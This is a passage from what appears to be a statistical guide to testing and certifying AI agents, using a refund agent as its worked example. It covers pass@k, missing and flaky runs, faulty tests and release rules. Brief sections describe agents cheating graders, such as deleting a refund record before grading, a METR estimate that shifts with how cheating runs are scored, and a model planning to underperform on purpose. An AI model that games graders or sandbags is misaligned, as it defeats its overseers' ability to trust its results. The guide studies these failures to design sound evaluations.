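where C(*n*, *k*) is again the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The first formula gives the share of all groups of *k* runs that contain at least one pass. The second gives the share that contain only passes.

If an agent passes a scenario in four of five runs, its pass^3 is 40%, because four of the ten ways to choose three runs leave out the failed one. Its pass@3 is 100%, because every group of three contains a pass. Cubing the pass rate instead would give 0.8³ = 51% for pass^3. Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average, because it can count the same successful run more than once.

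For a whole test set, the shop should calculate each scenario's value first and then take the average:

| *k* | Pass@k for the refund agent | Pass^k for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| 5 | 100% | 96.9% |

A supplier could truthfully report a score of 100% even though the agent made nine unauthorised refunds. Raising the overall pass rate to the fifth power would give 95.4% instead of the correct 96.9%, because that calculation ignores that four of the failures came from one scenario.

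The shop's claim is about the share of conversations that go wrong, so the relevant measure is the single-run rate, which is the same for pass@k and pass^k. Pass^k measures how often a request is handled correctly on all k runs. A pass^5 of 96.9% means that if five customers sent each request, about 3.1% of the requests would lead to at least one unauthorised refund. Pass@k is of little use for refunds, because nobody picks the best of several attempts before the money goes out.

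When someone can choose among several attempts, picking the one with the highest score can favour attempts that broke the rules. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, ten of the 312 repeated runs broke the task's rules on using data, and these ten included the seven highest scores. Rejecting the runs that broke the rules and then keeping the best of three attempts reliably produced a better program than a single attempt.

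Pass@k can also hide improvements that customers would notice. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on five kinds of business task. Its single-run success rate rose from 48% to 62% on banking support, and also rose on the other four. When each version had 20 attempts at each task, the two scored almost the same. The training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

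### How much agents vary

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much AI agents' results vary between runs, using 60,000 runs on 500 programming tasks. They tested six combinations of model and harness at two temperature settings, and ran every task ten times in each set-up. The overall score for the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. It had a 52.9% chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts, but only a 15.5% chance of solving it all five times.

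The gap also exists in stronger agents. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that GPT-5, in a harness for operating a desktop computer, solved about 78% of tasks in at least one of ten runs (pass@10) and about 36% in all ten (pass^10). In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

An average score can hide inconsistent results on individual tests. The coding agent in *AgentLens* averaged 67.28 points out of 100 over five runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. Yet it passed 16 of the 32 test situations on some runs and failed them on others. It passed another 15 every time and failed the remaining one every time.

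Variation between runs also makes it hard to tell whether a new version is better. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes about nine full runs of each version to detect a two-point improvement, and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, the weaker combination scored higher in 28% to 44% of comparisons based on three runs.

Most of these tasks are hard, and an agent that succeeds about half the time can vary far more between runs than one that avoids unauthorised refunds in 99% of conversations. The shop should therefore expect smaller swings in its overall rate, but a steady overall rate doesn't show that the agent handles each request consistently.

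### Reliability across 15 models

The broadest evidence comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The second was a subset of τ-bench containing the 26 airline tasks without known errors.

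The team then reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the format of the tools' data. They asked each agent how confident it was in its result and had a language model look for rule violations. From this they calculated twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

One measure of outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that passed. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. The refund agent would score 0.98. An agent that made an unauthorised refund every time would score 1, so a certifier using this measure also needs the failure rate.

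| Property | What Rabanser and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Same outcome on every run | Low across models, with no reliable improvement in the newest ones |
| Same actions on every run | Agents chose similar types of action but varied the order |
| Coping with broken tools and changed data formats | Near the maximum for most models |
| Coping with reworded instructions | Large differences between models, modest gains in the newest |
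| Calibration: confidence matches the success rate | Noticeably better in recent models |
| Discrimination: confidence is higher on successes than on failures | Generally better on τ-bench, no clear gain on GAIA |
| Keeping to the rules | Markedly fewer violations in recent models, though rare severe ones remain |

Calibration without discrimination would be of limited use to the shop. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every request and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the shop can't use that confidence to decide which refunds an employee should review.

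Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The team suggests that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Over the 24 months, the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The score excludes safety because an average could hide rare but severe harm.

Reliability needs its own measures, separate from capability. Rabanser and colleagues accept that these would be unnecessary for a model that never fails, but current agents are far from that. Of two agents with the same success rate, one may always fail on the same few requests while the other fails unpredictably. A shop using these agents could send the first agent's problem requests to an employee, but it couldn't do this for the second because it wouldn't know in advance which requests would fail.

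The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness each, and the team acknowledges that other researchers could reasonably choose different measures. Testing at temperature zero may also have made the agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best results. The 26 airline tasks are far too few to certify a 1% failure rate, since an agent that passed all of them could still have a true failure rate of about 11%. The study is better evidence about the general trend than about any one model.

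### Quarantine

Ordinary software has flaky tests too. On 1 March 2024, GitLab had more than 5,200 reports of flaky tests among 260,040 tests, or about 2%, according to its *Flaky tests management and processes*. Yet flaky tests contributed to at least 30% of the failures that stopped the company's main test pipeline each month. The same page cites GitHub's finding that 25% of its tests had been flaky at some point, and GitLab suspected that its own true share lay somewhere between 2% and 25%. GitLab also warns in *Flaky tests* that engineers who see too many flaky results start to disregard real failures. The possible causes of flakiness it lists include an unstable application, brittle tests and unstable test equipment.

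Writing tests with AI may add to the problem. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found 0.41 warning signs of flakiness per file in tests written by AI agents, compared with 0.30 in tests written by people. The signs included fixed waiting times and dependence on outside files. These figures are counts of patterns in the code and don't measure how often the tests gave mixed results.

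The usual remedy is quarantine, which GitLab's *Quarantining tests* defines as skipping a test in the automated pipeline while keeping it in the code for later repair. GitLab's *Test Quarantine Process* allows three days for a quick quarantine and three months for a long one, after which the company deletes the test. A test may return only after engineers have found and fixed the cause and it has passed consistently more than 100 times. Fixing the cause is important because 100 clean runs alone can't rule out a failure rate of 1%. In October 2025, GitLab's *Flaky Test Intervention* announced a mass quarantine of outstanding flaky tests and set 16 January 2026 as the last day to save them from deletion.

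This works well for development, where one unreliable test can hold up hundreds of engineers. GitLab did not expect a meaningful drop in code coverage even if it removed all 5,200 flaky tests. Removing flaky tests is also reasonable before the system under test has run. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) filters them out while building its coding benchmark, so the filtering can't discard failures by the agents tested later.

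The refund shop would be removing scenarios after seeing the agent fail them. Quarantining only the worst one would lower the result from 9 failures in 960 runs to 5 in 955, or 0.52%. Quarantining all six flaky scenarios would leave 930 runs with no failures. Treating those runs as independent would give an upper bound of 0.32%, well within the 1% claim, even though the agent had not changed.

A certificate should list every quarantined scenario with its results so far, the reason for setting it aside and the policy clauses it tested. If the apparatus caused the mixed results, the shop can leave the scenario out until it repairs the fault, but must recalculate coverage without that scenario. If the agent caused them, the failures stay in the reported rate.

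The shop could also narrow the claim. If the agent's worst failures all involve gift cards, the shop could block it from refunding them, pass those requests to an employee and exclude them from the intended use. It would then have to test the changed system on new scenarios. If the shop instead deleted the gift-card scenarios after three months, as GitLab's process would require, the agent could keep making the same unauthorised refunds.

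## Handling missing, invalid and faulty tests

The shop has results for the flaky scenarios it quarantines, but not for the 40 runs in which the payment simulator crashed. So far it has left those runs out of the failure rate, which is fair only if the agent would have failed about as often in them as in the other 960.

### System or apparatus

A tester can end up without a trustworthy verdict in five ways:

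| What happened | Example from the refund test | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The run never started | The testing budget ran out after 940 runs | The tester |
| The run crashed or timed out | The payment simulator stopped responding | Apparatus or agent |
| Nobody could grade the output | The agent recorded the refund amount as "the usual" | Agent, or unclear instructions |
| The agent cheated | It deleted a refund from the payment records before the grader read them | Agent |
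| The test was faulty | The answer key still has a 14-day limit | Apparatus |

Runs that never started are the easiest to overlook because they leave no log. A developer could stop testing early because the results look good, and an outsider would notice only by comparing the results with a list of planned runs.

When a test crashes, the tester has to read the log to find the cause. If the simulator ran out of memory, the test setup failed. If the agent had just asked the simulator to refund a negative amount, the agent may have caused the crash, and the real payment system might have reacted differently.

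A timeout usually counts against the agent, provided the limit resembles the one in service. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave AI models up to 100 steps to solve each of 146 problems in biological data analysis. The limit stopped 119 runs, all by two versions of xAI's Grok, and all of them failed. The two models made about seven formatting errors per run, and manual checks ruled out ambiguous instructions and technical faults as the cause. Excluding the 119 runs would reward the models for getting stuck, raising their combined accuracy from about 24% to 27%.

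Sometimes the cause of a missing result depends on what counts as part of the system. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored agents by the share of running time they cut from 32 scientific programs. The provider's safety filters stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's runs because the work appeared to involve cybersecurity or biology. The agent scored 59.4% with these runs counted as zero and 65.6% with them left out. Users would meet the same filters, which is a reason to count the runs. But normally an older Claude model would then take over, which the test set-up prevented. The refund shop can avoid the problem by testing its agent with the filters and fallbacks it will have in service.

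### Whether the lost cases were harder

Clinical trials have a similar problem when patients drop out. Statisticians distinguish three situations, in terms that go back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin:

- Results are missing completely at random if the loss has nothing to do with the case. A power cut might stop 40 arbitrary runs. Leaving them out makes the sample smaller but does not bias it.
- Results are missing at random, a confusing name, if the loss depends only on things the tester has recorded. The simulator might crash more often on gift-card requests, but no more often on those the agent would get wrong. The tester can then estimate the lost results from the other gift-card runs.
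- Results are missing not at random if the loss depends on the unseen result itself. The simulator might crash whenever the agent attempts a forbidden refund. The lost runs would then all be failures, and nothing in the other 960 results would reveal it.

The shop can rule out the first situation if it ran its scenarios in random order. The simulator crashed on all five runs of eight scenarios and never crashed on the other 192 scenarios. If crashes hit 4% of runs at random, the chance of a given scenario losing all five runs would be about one in ten million (0.04⁵). Either the eight scenarios contain something the simulator can't handle, or the shop ran them one after another while the simulator was down. The shop could tell which from the times in the log. If the scenarios' content caused the crashes, the requests are probably unusual, such as a refund split between a card and a gift card,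 and the agent may find them harder too.

Trials with a yes-or-no outcome often count a missing patient as a failure. Studies of quitting smoking commonly assume that people who stop replying have started smoking again, since people who relapse have less reason to stay in touch. This is cautious when the claim concerns one treatment, but it can mislead in a comparison. If the old treatment loses more patients for unrelated reasons, counting them as failures makes the new one look better by comparison. The shop would make the same mistake if it compared two versions of its agent, counted crashed runs as failures, and the simulator had crashed more often while testing the older version.

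### Counting rules for the refund agent

Suppose a tester plans *N* runs, sees *f* failures and has *m* missing results. If the missing runs had all taken place, the failure rate would lie between

*f*/*N* and (*f* + *m*)/*N*

The lower figure assumes that every missing run would have passed, and the upper one that every missing run would have failed. The gap between them is *m*/*N*, the share of runs that are missing. For the refund agent, the rules give:

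| Treatment of the 40 missing runs | Failures | Runs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 9 | 960 | 0.94% |
| Count them as passes (best case) | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Count them as failures (worst case) | 49 | 1,000 | 4.9% |
| Impute the overall rate of 0.94% | 9.4 | 1,000 | 0.94% |
| Impute a rate of 4% from similar requests | 10.6 | 1,000 | 1.06% |

Imputing a missing result means filling it in with an estimate. Imputing the overall rate gives the same answer as excluding the missing runs, because both methods treat those runs as typical. The last row covers the case where all eight scenarios involve gift cards and the agent failed 4% of its valid gift-card runs.

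The 1% limit lies between the best and the worst case, so the data do not show whether the claim is true. A single failure among the 40 missing runs would bring the rate to exactly 1.0%, which would contradict the claim of "fewer than 1%". Finding how many missing runs would have to fail to overturn a claim is called a tipping-point analysis. It is more informative here than the worst case, which assumes that an agent with very few failures elsewhere failed every missing run.

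These figures do not include sampling error. Even if all 40 runs had passed, the upper confidence bound would be about 2.1% after grouping the runs by scenario. In the worst case it would be about 8%. No treatment of the missing runs can support the claim, though an unfavourable one can make it look much worse.

Under the formula, if 4% of runs are missing, the worst-case failure rate is at least 4%, even if the agent passes every valid run. A shop that wants its claim of a 1% failure rate to hold in the worst case has to keep missing results well below 1%.

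When the apparatus caused the loss, rerunning is usually better than any of these calculations. The shop should repair the simulator, repeat all 40 runs with the same version of the agent and accept the results, whatever they are. Liu and colleagues specify each replacement run in advance and use its result even if it is worse than expected. Under these conditions, a rerun doesn't give the agent a second chance, as a retry after a valid failure would.

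A rerun can still help the agent by accident. In the first version of Accelerate Bench, some interrupted agents resumed their work with a new eight-hour limit. In 10 of the 91 such continuations covered by an earlier count, the original run and its continuation took more than eight hours in total. The shop's equivalent would be an agent that resumes a crashed conversation with its earlier notes, which it would not have with a new customer.

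### What recent benchmarks do

Benchmark designers haven't agreed on how to handle missing, invalid and faulty tests. *Benchy* (Daniel, Ibañez et al., 2026) describes a language for writing benchmarks in which an invalid output or a failed execution has no score of its own but counts as zero in the total. The detailed results therefore distinguish a wrong answer from no answer, though the total doesn't. This rule is simple and hard to exploit, but it can penalise a system for a dropped connection. If a record in the test data is faulty, the software stops the whole run, so the system being tested doesn't lose points for the tester's mistake.

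*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests how an agent reacts when results arrive from other agents to which it has delegated work. Zeng and colleagues never count a missing score as zero. They repeat any run lost to a documented technical fault, but never repeat or exclude a run because its score was low. If scores are still missing, any average must be reported with the number of tasks and runs it includes. However, an agent that ends a run before the crucial result arrives does score zero. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this fails to separate agents that leave too early from agents that respond badly.

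Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) chose differently in a similar case in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*. They work for Wajo and tested the company's own assistant, Fo, partly on whether it did things its user had not agreed to. In a few runs, an assistant never wrote the email that would have led to the temptation to do so, so they recorded no verdict on trust.

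For the refund agent, how to score an incomplete run depends on what the result is used for. If the agent ends the chat before the customer asks for a late refund, it has made no unauthorised refund, and it would presumably end the chat early in service too, so the run is a pass under the 1% claim. But the run doesn't test whether the agent respects the 30-day limit, so it shouldn't count towards coverage of that clause.

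Olieslagers and colleagues never count an inconclusive run as a pass, but they generally leave it out of the calculation, which is less strict than counting it as a failure. In their published figures, Fo broke its user's trust in 10 of 172 measured runs (5.8%), out of 180 planned. If it had also done so in all eight missing runs, the rate would be 10%. Claude Opus 5.5 with only basic instructions did so in 43 of 174 runs, and its rate would still be 24% (43 of 180) if it had done so in none of its six missing runs. Missing runs therefore can't explain Fo's lead, although the company did choose the tasks.

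Reporting scores both with failed runs counted as zero and with them excluded takes only one extra number. In *Auto-MD-bench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents build models that make medical predictions, such as a patient's risk of dying. One agent, AI Scientist v2, produced no valid file of predictions in 12 of its 45 runs. It scored 0.355 with these runs counted as zero and 0.467 without them. The next agent up, AIDE, scored 0.474 either way, so its lead was 0.119 under the first method and 0.007 under the second.

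The other three agents delivered a valid file every time, which suggests that AI Scientist v2 itself was at fault. A hospital that needed a working model would care about the lower score. AI Scientist v2 also had the lowest average calibration error of the four agents, but calibration error can only be measured on valid files, so that average leaves out the more than a quarter of its runs that produced nothing usable.

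Liu and colleagues publish the fullest account of their runs. For eight agents in the first version of their benchmark, it looks like this:

| What happened to the run | Runs |
|---|---|
| Scored | 768 |
| Connection to the model failed despite retries | 215 |
| Infrastructure cancelled the run | 108 |
| Infrastructure error during the run | 18 |
| Unclear error | 4 |
| Grader's result missing or faulty | 4 |
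| Valid, but not among the three most recent runs of that agent and task | 65 |
| Replaced by its own continuation | 13 |

The 349 runs in the second to sixth rows produced no usable result, almost one for every two scored runs. A table of final scores would not show this. The 65 valid runs left out deserve the closest look, because a tester could use such a category to discard bad results. Here the rule excluded runs based on completion time, regardless of score. The shop can publish a similar account in two rows, with 960 valid runs and 40 lost to the simulator.

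### Runs in which the system cheated

A run in which the system cheats has a verdict, but the verdict is invalid because the system passed without doing the task, perhaps by reading the answer key or altering the grader.

The way evaluators score runs in which a model cheats can largely determine the result. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. It is lower when cheating runs count as failures than when they count as successes.

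It is not obvious whether a cheating run should count as a success or a failure, because a shortcut doesn't show whether the model can do the task honestly. METR did not consider its figures robust. When the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, a single number would reflect the counting rule more than the model. A report is more useful if it gives the number of cheating runs and the result under each rule.

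The refund agent is a simpler case. If it pays an unauthorised refund and deletes the record, the money has left the shop, and the run is a failure even if the grader passed it. The shop should also search the traces of all passing runs for the same behaviour, since the grader would have missed it there too.

### The cautious direction

The shop tests for safe behaviour, so it should count a missing run as a failure unless it can repeat the run. Testers of dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network, face the opposite problem because every failed or missing run makes the model look less capable, and therefore safer.

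Suppose a developer wants to show that a model breaks into a practice network in fewer than 10% of attempts. Of 100 attempts, 5 succeed, 80 fail and 15 crash.

| Treatment of the 15 crashes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 5% |
| Exclude them | 5.9% |
| Count them as successes | 20% |

Only the last treatment is cautious, and the model exceeds the limit under it. Scoring missing runs as zero, as Benchy does, would be cautious in a test of how well a model does useful work but reckless in this one. Certifiers who reuse test software from ordinary benchmarks should check which rule is built in.

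Valid failures in a capability test can also be misleading. The model may have lacked a tool or run out of time, or a safety filter may have stopped it, as the provider's filters did in three Accelerate Bench runs. A test with those filters on would underestimate what the model could do for someone who got around them. A model might also fail on purpose, as Claude 3.7 once planned to do.

Testers can't reasonably count all 80 failures as successes, because every model would then look dangerous. They can instead remove the obstacles and try again with better tools and more time. Retrying until one attempt succeeds would hide faults in the refund agent, but it suits this question because an attacker can also try many times and needs only one success. Pass@k is therefore a better measure here than the single-run rate.

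### Audits that found faulty tests

Faulty tests are common even in benchmarks that many developers rely on. In an early example, a review of τ-bench found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, and larger audits followed.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

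The 59.4% applies only to the problems the auditors examined, which were ones where models did badly. The flawed problems they found make up about 16% of the full set of 500. Selecting problems this way was well suited to finding tests that reject good solutions, but not to finding tests that accept bad ones, because those tend to make a problem look easy. Tests that accept bad solutions are the worse fault for a safety certificate.

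In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics. The new version dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. Mathematicians had written these problems to have definite answers. A refund policy leaves more room for dispute, so the shop has no reason to expect fewer faults in its own answer key.

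### Correcting a test fairly

Suppose the shop reviews its nine failures and finds that the outdated 14-day limit caused two of them. It corrects those two verdicts and reports 7 failures in 960 runs, or 0.73%. Both corrections are right, but as with flaky tests, the shop also has to check a sample of its passes. If a random sample of 100 of the 951 passes contained one unauthorised refund that the grader had missed, the shop should expect about nine or ten among all the passes, which would raise the estimated failure rate to about 1.7%. An estimate based on one error in 100 is rough, but the error is enough to show that 0.73% is too low.

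Zeng and colleagues audited 405 randomly chosen runs to avoid a one-sided review. The auditors agreed with the automatic verdicts on 96.6% of the items scored, and technical faults explained every disagreement. The team then searched every model's runs for the same faults, repaired the test environment and repeated every affected run. They kept failures caused by the models themselves in the results.

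An exclusion rule can be one-sided even when a tester applies it to every system. Olieslagers and colleagues found that the simulated user in their tests made the wrong decision in 11% of 1,910 exchanges. They excluded a run only if the error could have changed something the run had failed, so a pass stood even if an error had helped the assistant get it. When they recalculated the results without any run that contained such an error, no rate moved by more than 2 percentage points and no system changed rank, so the one-sidedness did little harm in this case.

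Removing a test is safest when the reason does not depend on how any system performed. Liu and colleagues dropped three candidate tasks because the grading programs would have given every submission zero. In the shop, an employee could check each scenario and its answer key against the refund policy without seeing the agent's results. If the employee finds the 14-day limit in one answer key, the shop should check all 200 keys for it.

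The kind of fault determines how much the shop has to repeat. If only the answer key was wrong, it can regrade the 960 recorded conversations. If the agent received the wrong information, such as an old copy of the policy, the shop has to rerun the affected scenarios, because the agent might have behaved differently with the right information. The shop should decide whether to regrade or rerun before anyone calculates the new failure rate.

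Corrected tests also need a new version number. Liu and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of all 32 tasks for version 1.1 of their benchmark and keep its scores separate from the old ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.6% on version 1.0 and 37.9% on version 1.1. Version 1.1 also ran on a different computing platform, so the scores don't show how much of the rise came from the clearer descriptions. If the shop corrects its test after seeing the first result, the certificate should name the test version, list the corrections and give the failure rate before and after them.

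## Setting the rule that blocks a release

The shop has 9 failures in 960 valid runs and 40 missing results. Whether version 2.1 goes live now depends on the release rule, and the rules in common use disagree about these figures:

| Release rule | The agent's result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Block on any failure | 9 failures | Block |
| Observed failure rate below 1% | 0.94% | Release |
| The same, with missing runs counted as failures | 4.9% | Block |
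| Upper confidence bound below 1% | 1.6%, or about 2.2% after grouping runs by scenario | Block |
| No worse than the previous version | Depends on how version 2.0 did | Open |
| No severe failure | Depends on what the nine refunds were | Open |

If the shop did not choose a rule before testing, the product manager can now defend picking the one that releases the agent, and her colleague can defend picking any of the three that block it.

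### What each rule lets through

Suppose the shop had completed 960 independent runs with none missing. An agent's chance of release would depend on its true failure rate and on the rule:

| True failure rate | Block on any failure | Observed rate below 1% | Upper bound below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 15% | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 0.8% | 98% | 48% |
| 1% | Under 0.01% | 51% | 4% |
| 1.5% | Under 0.01% | 9% | 0.1% |

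The claim is "fewer than 1%", so releasing an agent at 1% or 1.5% would be a false pass, and blocking one at 0.2% or 0.5% would be a false block.

Blocking a release on any failure almost never lets an unsafe agent through here, but it stops 85% of agents that fail only once in 500 conversations. The rule is also easier to pass when the shop runs fewer tests. With 100 runs, the agent with a 0.2% failure rate would pass 82% of the time, and the agent with a 1% failure rate would pass 37% of the time.

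A threshold on the observed failure rate allows up to nine failures in 960 runs. It rarely blocks a good agent, but an agent whose true failure rate equals the threshold passes about half the time, even in a larger test.

A threshold on the upper confidence bound allows only four failures. However many runs the shop plans, this rule releases an agent whose true failure rate equals the limit at most 5% of the time, but it also blocks about half of the agents with a true failure rate of 0.5%. More runs would reduce these false blocks, so a developer with a good agent benefits from testing more.

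The shop can make any of these rules stricter by counting missing runs as failures.

Developers often compare an update with the version it replaces. If both versions face the same scenarios, the comparison depends on the scenarios where their results differ. Suppose version 2.1 fails five scenarios that version 2.0 passed, and passes one that version 2.0 failed. If two equally good versions differed on six scenarios, a split at least this bad for the new one would occur about 11% of the time, so a significance test at the usual 5% level would not block the update. A small test can therefore miss a real decline. Bhardwaj's AgentAssay, a framework for testing agents after a change, guards against this by passing an update only if the test was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a decline that matters.

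Even then, small declines can add up. If each release may be 0.2 percentage points worse than the last, five releases can take an agent from 0.9% to 1.9%, so the shop also needs an absolute limit.

The shop may also want a separate limit for severe failures, such as a refund to a stranger's account, so that a good average can't hide them. The limit is usually "none in testing", but zero failures in 960 independent runs are still compatible with a true rate of 0.3%, or about 150 such refunds in a month with 50,000 conversations. The shop would also need test scenarios aimed at this failure, and preferably a payment tool that can send refunds only to the account the customer used.

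### When strictness is justified

How strict the rule should be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose blocking a safe agent costs the shop *B* and releasing an unsafe one costs it *L*. After the test, the shop thinks the agent is unsafe with probability *q*. If it releases the agent, its expected loss is *qL*. If it blocks the agent, its expected loss is (1 − *q*)*B*. Blocking is the better choice when

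*qL* > (1 − *q*)*B*

which is the same as

*q* > *B*/(*B* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the highest probability of being unsafe at which the shop should still release.

The test result changes *q*. Suppose 10% of the agents that reach this stage are unsafe, and the test catches 80% of the unsafe ones but wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 agents:

| | Failed the test | Passed the test | All |
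|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Share unsafe | 64% | 2.3% | 10% |

If an unsafe release is 19 times as bad as a false block (*L* = 19*B*), an agent should be blocked when its probability of being unsafe is above 1/20, or 5%. An untested agent has a 10% probability of being unsafe, so it should stay blocked. Passing the test lowers that probability to 2.3%, which is low enough for release.

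If releasing an unsafe agent costs 99 times as much as blocking a safe one, the threshold is 1%, and even an agent that passed should stay blocked. To release agents that pass, the shop would need a test that catches at least 92 of the 100 unsafe agents instead of 80, with the same 5% of wrongful failures. It could also add a second test with the same error rates as the first, if the two tests' mistakes were independent. About 4 unsafe and 812 safe agents would pass both, so the probability that an agent passing both is unsafe would be about 0.5%. Running the same scenarios again wouldn't lower the probability this much, because an unsafe agent that passed once would probably pass again.

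Flaky test equipment weakens the evidence from both failures and passes. Suppose it raises the share of safe agents that wrongly fail from 5% to 40%. Then 360 safe agents fail along with the 80 unsafe ones, so only 18% of the agents that fail are unsafe. Among the agents that pass, 3.6% are unsafe, up from 2.3%.

At *L* = 19*B*, 18% is far above the threshold, so the shop should still block after a failure. But more than four out of five blocked agents would be safe, and staff who notice this will probably start to override the rule. At *L* = 4*B*, 18% is below the threshold of 20%, so a failure no longer justifies a block. Repairing the equipment restores the value of the test, whereas automatic retries would also hide many of the agent's own failures.

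### What makes an unsafe release expensive

How long a fault stays unnoticed can matter as much as how bad it is. Suppose a month's delay costs the shop $20,000 in wages for staff to answer customers, and an unauthorised refund costs $40 on average. An agent with a 3% failure rate would cost the shop $60,000 a month (50,000 × 3% × $40). If the shop notices after one month, the threshold for blocking the release is 20/(20 + 60), or 25%. If it takes six months, the loss is $360,000 and the threshold is about 5%. An agent that fails the flaky test has an 18% chance of being unsafe, so the shop should release it in the first case and block it in the second.

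Besides late detection, three conditions favour a strict rule:

- The harm is severe or irreversible. A shop may get money back from a regular customer, but it can't make a stranger forget a customer's address.
- Nobody can withdraw the system. OpenAI was able to restore the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies.
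- Many copies fail in the same way. Two employees seldom misread the refund policy identically, but every conversation with the agent has the same flaw.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, includes similar considerations. OpenAI prepares for a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

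The case for a strict rule is weaker if the shop can limit the damage, for instance by capping each refund at $20 or starting with a few customers. It is also weaker if the existing arrangement is worse. If employees make unauthorised refunds in 2% of conversations, blocking an agent with a true rate of 1.2% leaves the shop with more unauthorised refunds. The certificate would still have to record that the agent missed its 1% limit, but the shop might reasonably conclude that the limit was wrong for this decision and set a different one for the next version.

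### Inconclusive results

A release rule can include a third verdict, as AgentAssay does, for cases where the evidence is too weak to decide. The tester calculates a 95% confidence interval for the agent's pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. In one of Bhardwaj's examples, an agent must pass 85% of runs and passes 90%. The verdict is inconclusive after 100 runs and becomes a pass at 200.

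The refund agent failed 9 of 960 runs. If the runs are independent, the interval for its true failure rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. This includes the 1% limit, so the verdict is inconclusive, because the runs don't establish whether the true rate is above or below 1%.

AgentAssay's release gate lets an agent through if it passes and test coverage is high enough. It blocks an agent that fails and refers all other cases to a person. Bhardwaj includes this option because some teams would rather accept an uncertain result under human supervision than block every release that lacks proof. In the shop, however, that person may be the product manager who already wanted to sign. It helps to decide on the certificate and the release separately. An inconclusive result can't support a certificate, but the shop might still let the agent talk to a few customers without one.

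AgentAssay also gives each scenario its own verdict and passes a test set only if every scenario passes. This rule is far too demanding for the refund claim. One scenario would need 381 runs without a failure before its interval ruled out a failure rate above 1%, so 200 scenarios would take 76,200 runs. The shop's claim is about the average conversation, so a single verdict on the whole sample suits it better.

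### Stopping when the answer is clear

Unlike an ordinary test, a sequential test lets the shop look at the results after every run and decide whether to continue, because its error rates already allow for this. AgentAssay uses a method from the statistician Abraham Wald, the sequential probability ratio test. For the refund agent, it could work as follows:

1. The shop names a failure rate that it wants to release, say 0.2%, and one that it wants to stop, 1%. It accepts a 5% chance of getting either case wrong.
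2. It keeps a running total that starts at zero. A 1% agent is five times as likely to fail on a given run as a 0.2% agent, so every failure adds ln 5, or about 1.61. A clean run is slightly more likely from the better agent, so it subtracts ln(0.998/0.99), or about 0.008.
3. It releases the agent when the total falls to −2.94 and blocks it when the total rises to 2.94. These boundaries come from the accepted errors, since ln(0.95/0.05) is about 2.94.

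An agent that never fails passes after 366 runs, and each failure adds about 200 runs. On average, the test takes about 570 runs for an agent that fails 0.2% of the time and 400 for one that fails 1% of the time. A fixed-length test that allows four failures has about the same error rates but always takes 913 runs.

An agent with a true rate of 0.5% is harder to judge because its rate lies between the two named rates. Testing it takes about 800 runs on average and sometimes far more, so the shop should set a maximum number of runs and treat the result as inconclusive if a test reaches it.

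The refund agent's 9 failures and 951 passes give a total of about 6.8, well beyond the blocking boundary. A sequential test would have blocked the agent unless a long early run of passes had led to its release first. The interval method was inconclusive on the same data because it only checks whether the failure rate is above or below 1%. The sequential test compares how well rates of 1% and 0.2% explain the results, and 1% is clearly the better fit.

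Sequential testing makes the cost and duration of a test hard to plan. Testers also have to grade results as they arrive, and they can't count five runs of one scenario as five independent steps.

Bhardwaj reports that the method reduced the number of runs by 78% in his own experiments, which covered three scenarios and five models. One of his worked examples contains an arithmetic error. He gives about 109 runs for a fixed test, and 52 for a sequential test of a sound agent or 34 for a worse one. His formulas give about 190 runs for the fixed test and 54 for the sequential test with either agent. The corrected saving is still large, but it is no greater for the worse agent.

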